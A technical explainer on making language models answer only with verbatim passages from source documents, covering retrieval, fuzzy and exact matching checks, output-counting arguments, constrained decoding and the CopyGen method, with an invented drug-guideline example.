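# Restricting a language model to verbatim passages, and checking them with fuzzy matching

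## What it means to restrict a model to quotations

A language model answers a question by composing new text, and nothing in the process ties that text to a document. The answer can be fluent but wrong, an error researchers call hallucination. Such errors matter most when someone will act on the exact wording, such as a dose or a step in a maintenance manual. One remedy is to let the system answer only with passages copied from a set of documents, or to require it to attach a copied passage to every claim. Ordinary software then checks whether each passage appears in the documents.

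Few systems work this way. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence, nearly all published before 2025, and found that 75% aimed to cite their evidence and 13% to quote it. A citation points to a document, while a quotation shows readers the document's own words, so they don't have to search through, for example, a long medical guideline for the sentence that matters. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason to want quotations in medicine, where clinicians have little time to open what an answer cites.

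An invented passage from a drug guideline will serve as the example throughout:

> "Patients with reduced kidney function should not receive more than 5 mg of the drug per day. The limit may be raised to 10 mg after a specialist review. In the trial, two of the 40 patients who took 10 mg had a serious bleed."

The sentences have 17, 12 and 16 words. A system's source is the document or documents it may quote. A span is an unbroken stretch of the source, defined by its start and end, and a verbatim passage is output text identical to a span. The words "10 mg" occur twice in the example, so they match two spans, one about a permitted dose and one about a trial. Extraction means choosing spans as output. Free text is output that the model words itself and that no check ties to the source.

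### The pipeline

The documentation of an open-source framework, KR Labs' *Verbatim RAG*, lists five steps: process the documents, index them, retrieve the relevant ones, extract passages, and arrange the passages in a template. Most systems that answer from documents share the first three. A model can take in only a limited amount of text along with a question, so software first searches the collection for likely sections, a step known as retrieval. In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model then reads those sections and writes an answer in its own words. A quotation system differs from RAG only at that point. It shares a weakness with RAG: the retrieved text enters the model's input alongside the developer's instructions, so someone can plant text in a document that the model then follows as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

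In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied the framework to a library of computational linguistics research papers. They converted 114,475 PDF files to plain text with simple formatting marks and cut the papers along section boundaries into chunks of 500 to 5,000 characters. They put the section titles at the start of each chunk to help the search, then indexed the chunks both for word search and by embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Zhang and colleagues instead had a language model read summaries of the sections in four clinical guidelines and name the relevant ones, and this beat both word search and embeddings on their questions.

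After the system converts a PDF to text, every check runs against the converted text. The converter that Recski and colleagues used replaces some formulas and most figures with placeholders. If a converter loses a decimal point, a passage can match the converted text perfectly and still differ from the PDF.

Next the model picks passages. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) used a list of 32,000 in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token on the list, and the software selects one and appends it. A model therefore copies a sentence by retyping it token by token, and any token can come out wrong. Amar, Shapira and colleagues (2025) note in *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* that models told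 to copy sometimes deviate from the source.

Some methods don't rely on the model to retype passages accurately. A developer can number the sentences in the source and have the model return only numbers, though this works only for whole sentences. A classifier, which is a smaller network, can label each token of the source as evidence or not, and software then cuts out the stretches labelled as evidence. Constrained decoding still uses the generating model but blocks, at each step, every token that would break a rule, in this case that the text must continue a span of the source.

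A model restricted to quotations can still copy the wrong passage, and the scores in one small test leave a lot of room for that error. Recski and colleagues tested extractors on 100 query-chunk pairs and scored the overlap between the words each extractor picked and those human annotators had picked. Their best extractor, a classifier with 150 million parameters, reached 53.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and surplus words. The best large language model reached 48.7. The test had only 20 distinct queries, and the annotators, who were the researchers themselves, found the judgements hard. For one query they kept 92 characters out of about 4,700 in one chunk and 1,447 out of 1,902 in another.

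The code in KR Labs' *verbatim_core API Reference* then checks the passage with a single string search, which takes only a few lines. It trims blank space from the ends of the passage and searches the document for the remaining string. If the string is there, the code keeps the passage. Otherwise, it drops the passage and prints a warning.

A comparison this strict will reject a faithful passage because it has a curly quotation mark where the source has a straight one, an error called a false rejection. Normalisation prevents many false rejections by removing differences that should not count, such as letter case, spacing and quotation-mark style, before the comparison. Fuzzy matching tolerates more differences by finding the part of the source most similar to the passage and accepting the passage if their similarity reaches a set threshold. Many similarity measures are based on edit distance,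 the smallest number of character or word insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another.

Deleting "not" from the first sentence of the example leaves 16 of its 17 words in order but reverses its meaning. A lenient threshold would produce a false acceptance, meaning that the check passes a quotation that alters the source. Source replacement repairs this particular error because the system shows the matched words of the source instead of the words the model wrote. Amar and colleagues similarly use fuzzy matching to recover the span that the model was presumably copying.

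Finally, the system shows the passages. KR Labs' *Verbatim-RAG Demo* puts a numbered marker beside each one, and clicking the marker leads to the highlighted words in the source. By default, the framework's code displays at most five passages and treats the rest as citations only, so an exception stated in the sixth passage may not appear in the answer.

### Three designs

Suppose someone asks how much of the drug a patient with reduced kidney function may take.

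A quotation-only system returns only the first two sentences of the example. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) calls this extractive output and compares it to the snippets on a search results page. The model influences the answer only by choosing which spans to quote and, in some systems, their order.

A template system places the same two sentences inside some framing text, such as a heading or an introductory line. It matters a lot who writes the framing. *Build Hallucination-Free RAG with Verbatim* (2025), the developers' introduction to the KR Labs framework, describes three modes. In one, the developer writes a single template for all questions. In another, the developer writes several, and software picks the one whose sample questions are most like the user's. In the default mode, a language model writes a new template for every question,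 so the answer again contains free text.

Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, give an example that shows what can go wrong, though they present it as normal output. Their system used a hospital patient's notes to answer a question about him. The model wrote "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:", and the software listed three sentences from the notes beneath it. According to the third, the patient's wound was healing well. The answer therefore gives the healing of a surgical wound as a reason for the surgery, even though every listed sentence is verbatim. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the model-written templates can introduce inaccuracies "at the framing level". They also had to keep answers under 75 words, and when a filled template was too long, a model rewrote it, so some final answers were no longer entirely verbatim.

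In the third design, the model writes the answer itself and backs each claim with a quotation. It might write "The daily maximum is 5 mg unless a specialist approves more" and attach the first two sentences of the example as evidence. Zhang and colleagues built a system of this kind, in which the model follows each claim with a marker containing the name of a guideline section and a short quotation from it. If software removes the markers, complete prose remains. The check covers only what is inside the markers, not the free text around them.

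Real systems also fall between these designs. Worledge and colleagues had GPT-4 combine quotations into sentences using as few of its own words as possible. They generated each answer ten times and kept the version with the fewest unquoted words. In the versions they kept, 82% of the words were inside quotation marks. The remaining 18% can still include a "because" that the source lacks.

### Origins

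The idea is older than today's chatbots. In the late 2010s, researchers built pointer-generator networks, which could produce a word from their vocabulary or copy one from the input. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe this as soft copying, because it made words from the source more likely but didn't guarantee that any stretch of output matched the source. Extractive question answering did guarantee a match, because a network such as BERT read a question together with a passage, marked where the answer started and ended in the passage, and could only return that span. Answers were typically a short phrase, a name or a date, and these systems could not combine several sources into one explanation.

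GopherCite, which Menick and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2022, combined the two lines of work. The 280-billion-parameter language model read pages from Google Search, wrote a claim, and then quoted evidence for it, using constrained decoding to keep the quotation exact. Human raters judged its answers both plausible and supported by the quotation for 80% of questions in a set of factual queries and 67% in a set that called for explanations. When the system declined the third of questions on which it was least sure, those figures rose to 90% and 80%. These results no longer reflect what models can do. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the fourteen recent models they tested attach verbatim quotations to over 90% of their claims with only a prompt and no special training or decoding. The GopherCite paper's warning that "not all claims supported by evidence are true" still applies.

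### Four properties of a quotation

The warning distinguishes support from truth. Two other properties are distinct from both, and a quotation can have any one of the four but lack another.

The first property is that the words occur in the source. "The limit may be raised to 10 mg" occurs in the example, and a computer can confirm this by comparing strings. The verbatim check tests only this property.

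A verbatim quotation can still change the meaning of its source. The source sentence continues "after a specialist review", so a quotation that stops at "10 mg" turns a conditional permission into a general one. Worledge and colleagues' definition of a quoted answer requires that quotations not misrepresent their original context, but their software only matched strings and left readers to judge the context.

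A quotation supports a claim if it is enough to establish the whole claim. The last sentence of the example does not support the claim that 10 mg of the drug causes a serious bleed in 5% of patients. The 5% is correct, since it is two in 40, but without knowing how many patients bled without the drug, we can't conclude that the drug caused anything. Zhang and colleagues measured how often verbatim quotations fail to support their claims. Claude Opus 5 attached at least one verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, and the quotations fully supported 37.1% of them. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. In most of the remaining cases, the quotations supported only part of the claim. A language model judged support from only the question, the claim and the quotations, so it could not detect when a quotation had been cut off before its condition. A quotation judged to fully support a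 claim may therefore still lack the second property.

A quotation-only answer can still imply a claim that its source doesn't support, because the reader takes the passage as an answer to the question. If the question was whether 10 mg is safe and the system returns only the sentence about the specialist review, the reader will probably infer that it is safe, although that claim appears nowhere in the source.

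The last property is truth. Suppose the count in the trial report is wrong and three patients bled. The quotation "two of the 40 patients who took 10 mg had a serious bleed" is then exact and in context, and it fully supports the claim that two of the 40 bled, but the claim is false. Comparing the quotation with the source can't reveal the error, because the source contains the same error.

Evaluations can easily confuse whether a quotation supports a claim with whether the claim is true. Menick and colleagues told their raters that the evidence must be enough to convince them that the whole answer is true, and that an answer they knew to be false did not count as supported. Under the second rule, two raters could disagree about the same claim and quotation only because one knew more about the subject. Zhang and colleagues come closer to isolating support by showing the judge only the question,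 the claim and the quotations, but the judge is a language model, and its background knowledge can still affect its judgment.

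## How much the restriction limits what can be said

The number of different outputs a rule permits measures how much choice it leaves a model that may only quote. This number depends heavily on seemingly minor details, such as whether a quote may differ from the source by a few words and whether the system may join short pieces.

### Counting spans

In a source of n words, a span that starts at the first word can end in n places, one that starts at the second word can end in n − 1, and so on down to a single place for the last word. The total is n(n + 1)/2. The 45-word guideline therefore has 45 × 46 / 2 = 1,035 spans. (Nine of them repeat the text of another span, because words such as "mg" and "the" recur, so there are 1,026 different texts.)

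These counts grow quickly, so bits are a convenient unit for them. One bit is a choice between two options, and each additional bit doubles the number of options. Ten bits give 1,024 options, so picking a span from the guideline takes about 10 bits.

*EfficientQA* (2021), which describes a question-answering system, applies the same formula to a text of 500 tokens and gets about 100,000 spans. Few of them could answer any question, so the system uses a trained model to discard most of them before it receives a question. Castel, Ram and colleagues (2021), in *How Optimal is Greedy Decoding for Extractive Question Answering?*, instead had a language model compute the probability of every span in a passage and returned the most probable. Spans that start at the same token are all beginnings of the longest one, so the model can score them in a single pass, and a passage of n tokens needs only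 n passes.

### What a tolerance adds

Suppose the source has 2,000 words, the output has 40, and any word that doesn't have to come from the source can be one of 20,000.

| Rule for a 40-word output | Permitted outputs | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of one span | 1,961 | 11 |
| One span with 6 words replaced | 1,961 × 3,838,380 × 20,000^6 | 119 |
| Free text | 20,000^40 | 572 |

An exact copy can start anywhere from the 1st word to the 1,961st. The second row uses Amar and colleagues' tolerance for matching a model's output to the source. It allows an edit distance of up to 15% of the output's length, which is six edits for 40 words. There are C(40,6) = 3,838,380 ways to choose six positions out of 40 and 20,000^6 ways to fill them. These choices add about 108 bits to the 11 bits for choosing the passage.

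Tolerance therefore adds far more choice than selection does. Even one permitted replacement gives about 800,000 versions of each span, or 20 bits.

The closest published count of the texts a fuzzy match would accept comes from research on how often models reproduce memorised training text almost word for word. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 1,599,951 texts match a 50-token passage with at most one token replaced, and about 1.25 trillion match with at most two. They also prove that edit distance allows at least as many texts as replacement alone. The 108-bit figure covers only replacements, so it understates what a 15% edit distance allows.

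All of these counts are upper bounds because they include nonsense. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a text in which "jazz" replaces "the", which a model has almost no chance of producing. But the comparison holds even without the nonsense. Suppose each word in the passage had just one sensible alternative, such as "may" for "must" or 50 for 5. Swapping up to six of the 40 words would produce about 4.6 million versions, or 22 bits, which is twice as many bits as it takes to pick the passage. Deleting up to six words gives at most as many versions again, needs no new vocabulary, and could reverse the meaning of a sentence by removing "not".

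Amar and colleagues also cap the tolerance at ten tokens, which lowers the permitted share of changed words in a 200-word passage to about 5%. Ten replacements still add about 197 bits. None of those bits reach the output of their system, because it uses source replacement, which displays the source's wording instead of the model's. If a system accepts a near match and displays the model's wording, all the added bits reach the reader.

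### What exact copying rules out

A system restricted to exact copying can't quote a limit of 15 mg, a manufacturer's name or a web address from the guideline, because the guideline contains none of these. Names, figures and links are some of the most damaging things a model can make up, and the restriction keeps invented ones out of the quotations.

This holds only if passages consist of whole words. The guideline's last sentence contains the characters "0 patients who took 10 mg had a serious bleed", because its "40" ends in a zero. A plain string search like the one in KR Labs' code would accept that as a quotation. The check should therefore require a passage to start and end at a word boundary. It should also use its own definition of a word boundary, because search software commonly treats the decimal point in "2.5 mg" as one, which would let "5 mg" pass.

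The restriction also excludes true statements that don't appear verbatim in the source. The system can't convert two in 40 to 5%, point out that a guideline is out of date, or answer "no" if the source doesn't contain that word. It can't tell the user that the guideline doesn't mention children, unless the developer has written a fixed message for such cases.

How much the restriction limits a model's answers depends on the questions. Castel and colleagues tested a language model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Before any training on the task, only 33.1% of the model's unrestricted answers were spans of the passage, and forcing it to return the most probable span raised its F1 score from 50.4 to 60.0. After 1,024 training examples, both methods scored 91.2, and 95.3% of the unrestricted answers were spans. The restriction did no harm there, but every SQuAD question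 has an answer that someone marked in the passage, so the result may not apply to questions that call for a comparison, a calculation or an inference. *RACE* (2017), which introduced a reading test built from examinations, objected to span-based tests partly for this reason, arguing that restricting answers to spans "may be unrealistic".

### What stays open

The model still chooses which span to show, and where that span starts and ends. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, divide copying into three decisions: when to begin, how far to copy and when to stop. They found that current models mainly err by drifting in the middle of a span and writing a plausible wrong word, or by copying past the point where they should have stopped. A verbatim check catches the drift, but it misses a span that runs too long or stops too early, because all the words in that span are in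 the source.

If the system returns several spans, their order is another choice. Eight sentences have 40,320 possible orders, or about 15 bits. *Inferring Strategies for Sentence Ordering in Multidocument News Summarization* (2011) describes an experiment in which people arranged sets of sentences from news reports into readable texts. One set had many acceptable orders, although most orders would probably be unacceptable. Order can suggest a sequence of events or a cause. For instance, putting the guideline's trial result before its dose limit makes the limit look like a response to the bleeds.

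It also matters how a system joins the spans it quotes. It can show each span in its own box, mark the cuts with an ellipsis, or run the spans together as one sentence. One of the examples that Menick and colleagues wrote to teach GopherCite its format quotes an accounting article as "The balance sheet [...] best demonstrates the basic accounting equation". In the article, the second part begins with "This statement". The quotation fairly replaces those words with the name of the statement, and the ellipsis shows that text was cut.

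The system can also return nothing. One of the six tasks that Amar and colleagues collected is to find sentences in medical abstracts that support or refute a claim, and in 37% of cases the right answer is to select nothing. But if the model returns nothing because it missed a relevant passage, a reader may wrongly conclude that the documents don't contain one.

The model can also still write anything in its free text. GopherCite's software, for example, enforces copying only once the model starts a document title or a quotation. Under the assumptions above, the model has 20,000 options for a single free word, more than the 1,961 it has for an exact 40-word passage. The claim "The daily maximum is 5 mg unless a specialist approves more" has 11 words and so about 157 bits of choice, however strictly software checks the quotation attached to it.

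### Short spans

The 11 bits for exact copying assume one unbroken span. If a system may join spans as short as a single word, the limit mostly disappears. From the guideline, a model can take "Patients", "should", "receive" and "10 mg":

> Patients should receive 10 mg

The pieces are all exact copies in their original order, so a rule against reordering wouldn't help. The first three come from a sentence that forbids exceeding 5 mg, but they leave out the word "not".

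For a 40-word output from the 2,000-word source, the choice grows with the number of pieces:

| Pieces joined | Bits |
|---|---|
| 1 piece of 40 words | 11 |
| 2 pieces of 20 words | 22 |
| 4 pieces of 10 words | 44 |
| 8 pieces of 5 words | 88 |
| 40 single words | 378 |

The last row assumes that the source contains 700 different words. Each additional piece requires another choice of starting point, which adds about 11 bits, until the pieces are so short that many of them are identical. At 378 bits, the output has about two thirds of the freedom of free text. The table also shows that the 15% tolerance adds more choice to one 40-word quotation than cutting it into eight pieces would.

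*Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) defines two measures of how much a summary copies from its article. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in fragments copied from the article. Density is the average length of the fragment each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. *Newsroom* introduced density because an article's words can be reordered to convey ideas that the article doesn't contain. "Patients should receive 10 mg" has a coverage of 1.0 but a density of 1.4, while the guideline's first sentence, quoted whole, has a density of 17.

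Real texts can combine high coverage with low density. *SciNews* (2024) compared news reports about research with the papers they describe and found a coverage of 0.74 and a density of 0.94. Dividing density by coverage suggests that a copied word typically sat in a fragment of about 1.3 words. The journalists wrote freely, yet about three quarters of their words also occurred in the papers. Checking that an answer's words occur somewhere in a long source therefore establishes very little about the answer.

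The obvious fix is to set a minimum length. During training, Menick and colleagues penalised quotations below a minimum length of 5. For joined quotations, the minimum has to apply to each piece, because "Patients should receive 10 mg" is already five words long. Even then, a low minimum still allows false combinations. For example, a five-word piece and a four-word piece can be joined to make "Patients with reduced kidney function had a serious bleed", although the guideline doesn't mention the kidney function of the patients who bled.

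No reasonable minimum length prevents a misleading cut within a single sentence. "Receive more than 5 mg of the drug per day" is an unbroken ten-word span of the guideline (apart from the capital letter), and it reads as an instruction to exceed the limit. Requiring whole sentences prevents this because the passage must then include "should not". It also reduces the guideline's 1,035 possible spans to six, each an unbroken run of whole sentences.

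A model restricted to whole sentences still needs a cap on how many it can return. If the 2,000-word source has 100 sentences and the model may return any selection of them in their original order, there are 2^100 possible outputs, or 100 bits. A cap of five sentences reduces that to about 26 bits, or 33 if the model may also choose the order. The cap doesn't replace the length rule, because "Patients should receive 10 mg" can be assembled from only four pieces, which is within the KR Labs default of five.

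Both rules have drawbacks. *Learning Recurrent Span Representations for Extractive Question Answering* (2016) mentions an earlier method that narrowed down the candidate spans in advance, which made 20.7% of the questions unanswerable. In two news-article tasks that Amar and colleagues collected, the spans people had marked averaged only 13 to 14 tokens, so a whole-sentence rule would often return more than they wanted. In another of the collected tasks, built from evidence that debaters prepared for reading aloud, a selection can include single words. Whole sentences suit a drug guideline, where losing a condition is worse than showing a few extra words, but they'd be a poor choice for a system that has to return a name or a date.

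### Variety is not harm

Counts of permitted outputs measure how much of an answer can come from the model's choices rather than the source, but not how much harm those choices can do. When the question is whether 10 mg is safe, choosing between the guideline's last two sentences involves only one bit of information, but it can determine whether the answer reassures or alarms the reader, even if both sentences are true. Menick and colleagues saw GopherCite select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. By contrast, most of the altered passages that a 15% tolerance permits are gibberish, which a reader would notice at once.

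The number of bits also doesn't reflect the range of positions a larger source makes available. Choosing a 40-word passage from a library of 100 million words takes about 27 bits, less information than two words of free text carry. Yet a library that size probably contains a sentence in favour of almost any position on a disputed question, so a model that may only quote can still argue for almost any side.

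Reducing the number of possible outputs can make an answer worse. A system that can return up to two sentences can include both the 5 mg limit and the exception that a specialist may approve. With a cap of one sentence, it has fewer possible outputs but must leave out the limit or the exception.

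## Getting a model to copy exactly

A language model that copies a passage by retyping it can get any token wrong. A developer can let the model type freely and catch the errors afterwards. Three other methods prevent the errors, either by limiting what the model can type or by having software do the copying.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for exact quotations and check them | Every passage that passes is verbatim, but some may fail | One generated token per token quoted, plus retries | Any language model and a string search |
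| Have the model name sentence numbers while code copies the text | Verbatim text for every number that exists | A few tokens per passage | Any language model and a sentence splitter |
| Constrained decoding | Verbatim text, if the constraint has no bugs | One generated token per token quoted, plus a lookup at each step | Control over how the model picks each token |
| A classifier that marks words in the source | Verbatim text | One pass of a small network over each section | Labelled examples for training |

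These guarantees cover only the wording. With any of the four methods, a system can return a genuine passage that doesn't answer the question.

### Asking and checking

The easiest method is to ask the model for quotations. KR Labs' *Verbatim Core (Extractor)* describes a component that does this, sending small documents to the model in batches and large ones individually. The component doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it works with any model that offers an OpenAI-compatible interface.

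Longer passages are harder to copy exactly. If a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will copy a 40-token sentence perfectly 96% of the time, but a 200-token paragraph only 82% of the time. With GopherCite, Menick and colleagues found it difficult to get verbatim quotations, especially long ones, using only examples in the prompt. After a short round of training on about 5,000 good answers, around 75% of the model's quotations were perfect. The clinical study *Verifiable by Construction* found that newer models do better with a prompt alone.

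How a system handles rejected passages also affects what the reader learns. Suppose a guideline sets a 5 mg limit and then says "The limit may be raised to 10 mg", but the model writes "increased" instead of "raised". A strict check rejects the sentence. If the system simply drops it, the reader sees the 5 mg limit without the exception, even though nothing shown is false. The system could instead ask the model to try again, which takes longer, or use source replacement.

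### Naming a passage instead of typing it

A developer can avoid copying errors by numbering the source's sentences. For the guideline, the model would return "1, 2" and software would copy sentences 1 and 2 into the answer. The model writes two numbers instead of 29 words, so it cannot change "raised" to "increased".

KR Labs use the same idea one step later in their pipeline. The model that writes the framing text puts numbered placeholders where the quotations should go, and software replaces each placeholder with a passage. This prevents the model from altering a passage when arranging the answer, though it can still write a misleading introduction.

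Errors are harder to detect when the model returns sentence numbers instead of copied text. A mistyped word makes a string search fail, which alerts the developer, but a wrong sentence number can still retrieve a real sentence from the source. Code can reject sentence 7 of a three-sentence source, but it can't detect that the model returned 3 when the answer was in sentence 2.

Character positions, or offsets, can mark passages shorter than a sentence, but they make this worse. The guideline's second sentence runs from character 93 to character 152. If the model gives the end as 125, the software copies "The limit may be raised to 10 mg" and leaves out the specialist review. Language models read tokens rather than characters, so they are poorly suited to giving exact character counts. Asking for the sentence number along with the sentence's first and last few words is safer, because software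 can then check that the two agree.

Sentence numbers also depend on the software that splits the text. Suppose the guideline contained the words "should not receive more than approx. 5 mg of the drug per day". A crude splitter would end the sentence after "approx." and treat "5 mg of the drug per day" as a new sentence. If the model returned the number of that second sentence, the reader would see what looks like a recommended dose.

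### Constrained decoding, one token at a time

GopherCite generates its claim, the title of a document and a quotation as a single string, with special markers around each part. The software that controls generation uses these markers to switch between two basic modes. In free mode, the model may choose any token. In quotation mode, the software blocks every token that would make the text differ from the source.

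The full version that Menick and colleagues describe has seven states. The model can write any token before and during a claim. After closing the claim, it must open a document title that exactly matches the title of a document in its input, and then open a quotation. After the quotation closes, it can write freely again or start another claim.

Suppose the model has written the claim "The daily maximum is 5 mg unless a specialist approves more" and has opened a quotation from the guideline. If every word is one token and capital letters count, these are some of the choices it could face:

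| Quotation so far | Words that can continue it |
|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | any of the 38 different words in the guideline |
| the | drug, trial, 40 |
| The | limit |
| 10 mg | after, had |
| The limit may be raised to 10 mg | after |

The model can also close the quotation. Everything else in its vocabulary is off limits, apart from one exception described below.

At each step, the model gives every token a score, called a logit, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. To block a token, the software lowers its score so far that its probability becomes zero, and the probabilities of the remaining tokens rise so that they still add up to one.

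Blocking tokens that don't match the source can make a quotation end too early. Suppose that after "The limit may be raised to 10 mg" the model gives a 60% probability to "following", 25% to "after" and 15% to closing the quotation. The source has "after", so the software blocks "following", and the remaining probabilities become 62.5% for "after" and 37.5% for closing. This prevents a paraphrase, but if the software samples tokens from these probabilities, it also makes the quotation more than twice as likely to end before the condition that "after" introduces.

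As an exception, GopherCite's rule also lets the model begin a new quotation inside the current one, using any token that occurs in the documents. Taken literally, this would allow "Patients should receive 10 mg", so each piece needs a minimum length here too.

A developer who adds a constraint should also keep the string search. Menick and colleagues still penalised quotations that didn't match the source during training, because their constraint was an unfinished prototype. Constraining the output also requires control over the choice of each token. That is straightforward for a developer who runs the model, but many hosted services don't offer it.

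#### Early choices and whole spans

Blocking tokens one at a time can leave the model stuck with a poor first choice. The guideline contains "Patients" once, at the start of the dose limit, and "patients" once, in the trial result. Suppose the model gives "patients" a probability of 0.5 and "Patients" 0.4, and the software always picks the more probable token. The model then starts with "patients", and the only word that can follow is "who". It must quote the trial result or stop, even if the dose limit would have been far more probable as a whole.

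Castel and colleagues avoid this by comparing complete spans. They multiply the probabilities of all the words in a span, then multiply by the probability that the model stops there:

P(span) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × … × P(stop | the whole span)

If "who" has a probability of 0.01 after "patients", no span starting with "patients who" can score above 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. If "with" has a probability of 0.9 after "Patients", spans starting with "Patients with" can score up to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The dose limit therefore scores much higher, unless its later words are very improbable.

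This method beat ordinary decoding by an average of 11.3 F1 points across eight question-answering datasets when the model had no training examples. The gap fell to 2.8 points with 16 examples and to 0.3 with 1,024. So a little training taught the model to copy short answers nearly as well as a method that considers every span. The experiments used an 800-million-parameter model and answers much shorter than a guideline paragraph, so the gap might close more slowly for long quotations.

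Castel and colleagues also looked at cases where ordinary decoding missed the expected answer but their method found it. In almost half of these cases, the answer from ordinary decoding was correct but worded differently. For example, the model had written "60%" for "sixty percent", or "Queen Elizabeth II" where the passage had only "the Queen". Both are fine for someone who wants an answer, and "Queen Elizabeth II" may even be more useful. But both are errors in a quotation, and the queen's name comes from the model rather than the passage.

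#### When tokens don't line up

A constraint on tokens can also block an exact quotation. Castel and colleagues found that their software split "(1971)" into the tokens "(19", "71" and ")", while "1971" on its own was a single token. That token doesn't occur in the tokenised passage, so the method couldn't return "1971", even though the year appears in the text.

This token mismatch affected between 2% and 9% of the test questions in six datasets. On biomedical questions, the method scored 95.6 where the tokens lined up and 59.0 where they didn't. Ordinary decoding did slightly better overall on that dataset because it could still write the correct answer when the tokens didn't line up. A developer can avoid the problem by applying the constraint to characters, so that the model may use any token whose characters continue the source.

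#### Quoting after the claim

GopherCite finishes its claim before it looks for a quotation, and the software then requires it to quote something even if the documents contain nothing that supports the claim. Unless the model can withdraw the claim or report that it found no evidence, the constraint puts a genuine quotation next to an unsupported statement.

*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) reverses the order. The system first selects the relevant parts of the source, then writes each statement from them. For the guideline, it would select the 5 mg limit and the specialist exception before writing a sentence about the maximum dose. The citations were far shorter than those of earlier methods and cut the time people needed to check the facts by almost 50%. However, the model still writes the final text freely, so it can select the right passages and then misstate them.

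### CopyGen

Constrained decoding ensures that a quotation matches the source, but it doesn't help determine where the quotation should end. CopyGen, which Zhang and colleagues present in *When Copying Is Hard*, is designed to prevent both wrong words and wrong endings. It adds three small trained networks to a language model and leaves the model unchanged.

The researchers tested it on four tasks:

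- **Contracts:** find several named clauses in a contract filed with the US financial regulator and return them in JSON, a format that lets software read each clause as a separate field.
- **Literature:** copy a passage from a biomedical paper, such as the description of a procedure.
- **Code:** briefly explain a block of Python code and then reproduce it.
- **Random sequences:** copy a long, meaningless string that looks like a private security key.

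They scored the answers by exact match, the percentage of outputs identical to the expected answer. Before comparing them, they removed blank lines and spaces at the beginning and end. For code, they also ignored other differences in spacing. Any other difference, even one character, made the whole answer count as wrong.

#### How it works

CopyGen can start copying only when the end of the model's output matches at least five tokens in a row from the source. Suppose the model has written "The limit may be raised to". Software finds the longest stretch at the end of this output that also occurs in the source, which here is all six words. This match is long enough, so one of the small networks determines whether to start copying or let the model continue as usual. CopyGen can't prevent errors in the first few words of a quotation, because the model writes them before copying can start.

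The next network proposes how many tokens to copy. For example, it might propose the nine words "10 mg after a specialist review. In the trial". The proposal doesn't need to be accurate because CopyGen can shorten it. In the literature task with one of the models, the median proposal was 197 tokens and the median accepted length was 140.

CopyGen then verifies the proposed words by running them through the language model. At each position, it subtracts the highest score of any other token from the source word's score. Zhang and colleagues call this difference the source margin. Most correct words have a large positive margin, and most errors occur where the margin is near zero. The third network adjusts each margin by up to 8 points in either direction, and CopyGen keeps the words before the first one whose adjusted margin is zero or negative.

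In the example, the model might score a full stop slightly higher than "after", which gives "after" a margin of −0.4. An adjustment of +2 would keep "after" and the condition it introduces. At "In", the relevant sentence has ended, but the model might still score continuing slightly higher than stopping, with a margin of +0.5. An adjustment of −2 would end the copy before "In". CopyGen would then output "10 mg after a specialist review."

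The paper traces two real errors, and in both the correct token had a negative margin, as "after" does here. In one, the model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" while copying a key. In the other, it stopped after the first sentence of a laboratory procedure and left out the sentence about the control cells. CopyGen corrected both by raising the margin. Without the adjustments, the average score for Qwen3-8B, one of the models tested, dropped from 77.0% to 60.5%, almost exactly what it scored without CopyGen.

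If CopyGen rejects the first proposed word, the model generates one token in nearly the usual way, and that token can be anything. CopyGen therefore makes exact copies more likely but doesn't guarantee them, so a system that uses it still needs to check its quotations.

#### Results

The first four columns of scores are averages over three small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the scores for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, used without CopyGen.

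| Task | Ordinary decoding | Rule-based constraint | CopyGen | Fine-tuning alone | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7% | 0.0% | 23.6% | 95.0% | 56.0% |
| Literature | 62.3% | 62.5% | 86.4% | 90.6% | 77.2% |
| Code | 76.9% | 89.4% | 82.7% | 98.3% | 97.4% |
| Random sequences | 54.5% | 54.5% | 88.4% | 81.3% | 99.2% |
| Average | 51.9% | 51.6% | 70.3% | 91.3% | 82.5% |

Like GopherCite's constraint, the rule-based constraint blocks tokens that don't continue the source. It scored zero on contracts, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the JSON format. In JSON, a line break inside text becomes a backslash followed by n, and a quotation mark needs a backslash before it. A contract contains neither combination, so a constraint that compares the raw characters probably blocks the output that the task requires. A developer can avoid this by having software build the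 JSON after the model selects the passages. On code, where the output doesn't need this conversion, the same constraint beat CopyGen.

On average, fine-tuning, which means training the language model on examples of the task, helped much more than CopyGen. A few hundred contracts were enough to raise the score from 13.7% to 95.0%. Adding CopyGen to the fine-tuned models raised the overall average from 91.3% to 95.2%, with nearly all the improvement on random sequences. Fine-tuning seems the better place to start for someone who can fine-tune a model and has examples to train it on.

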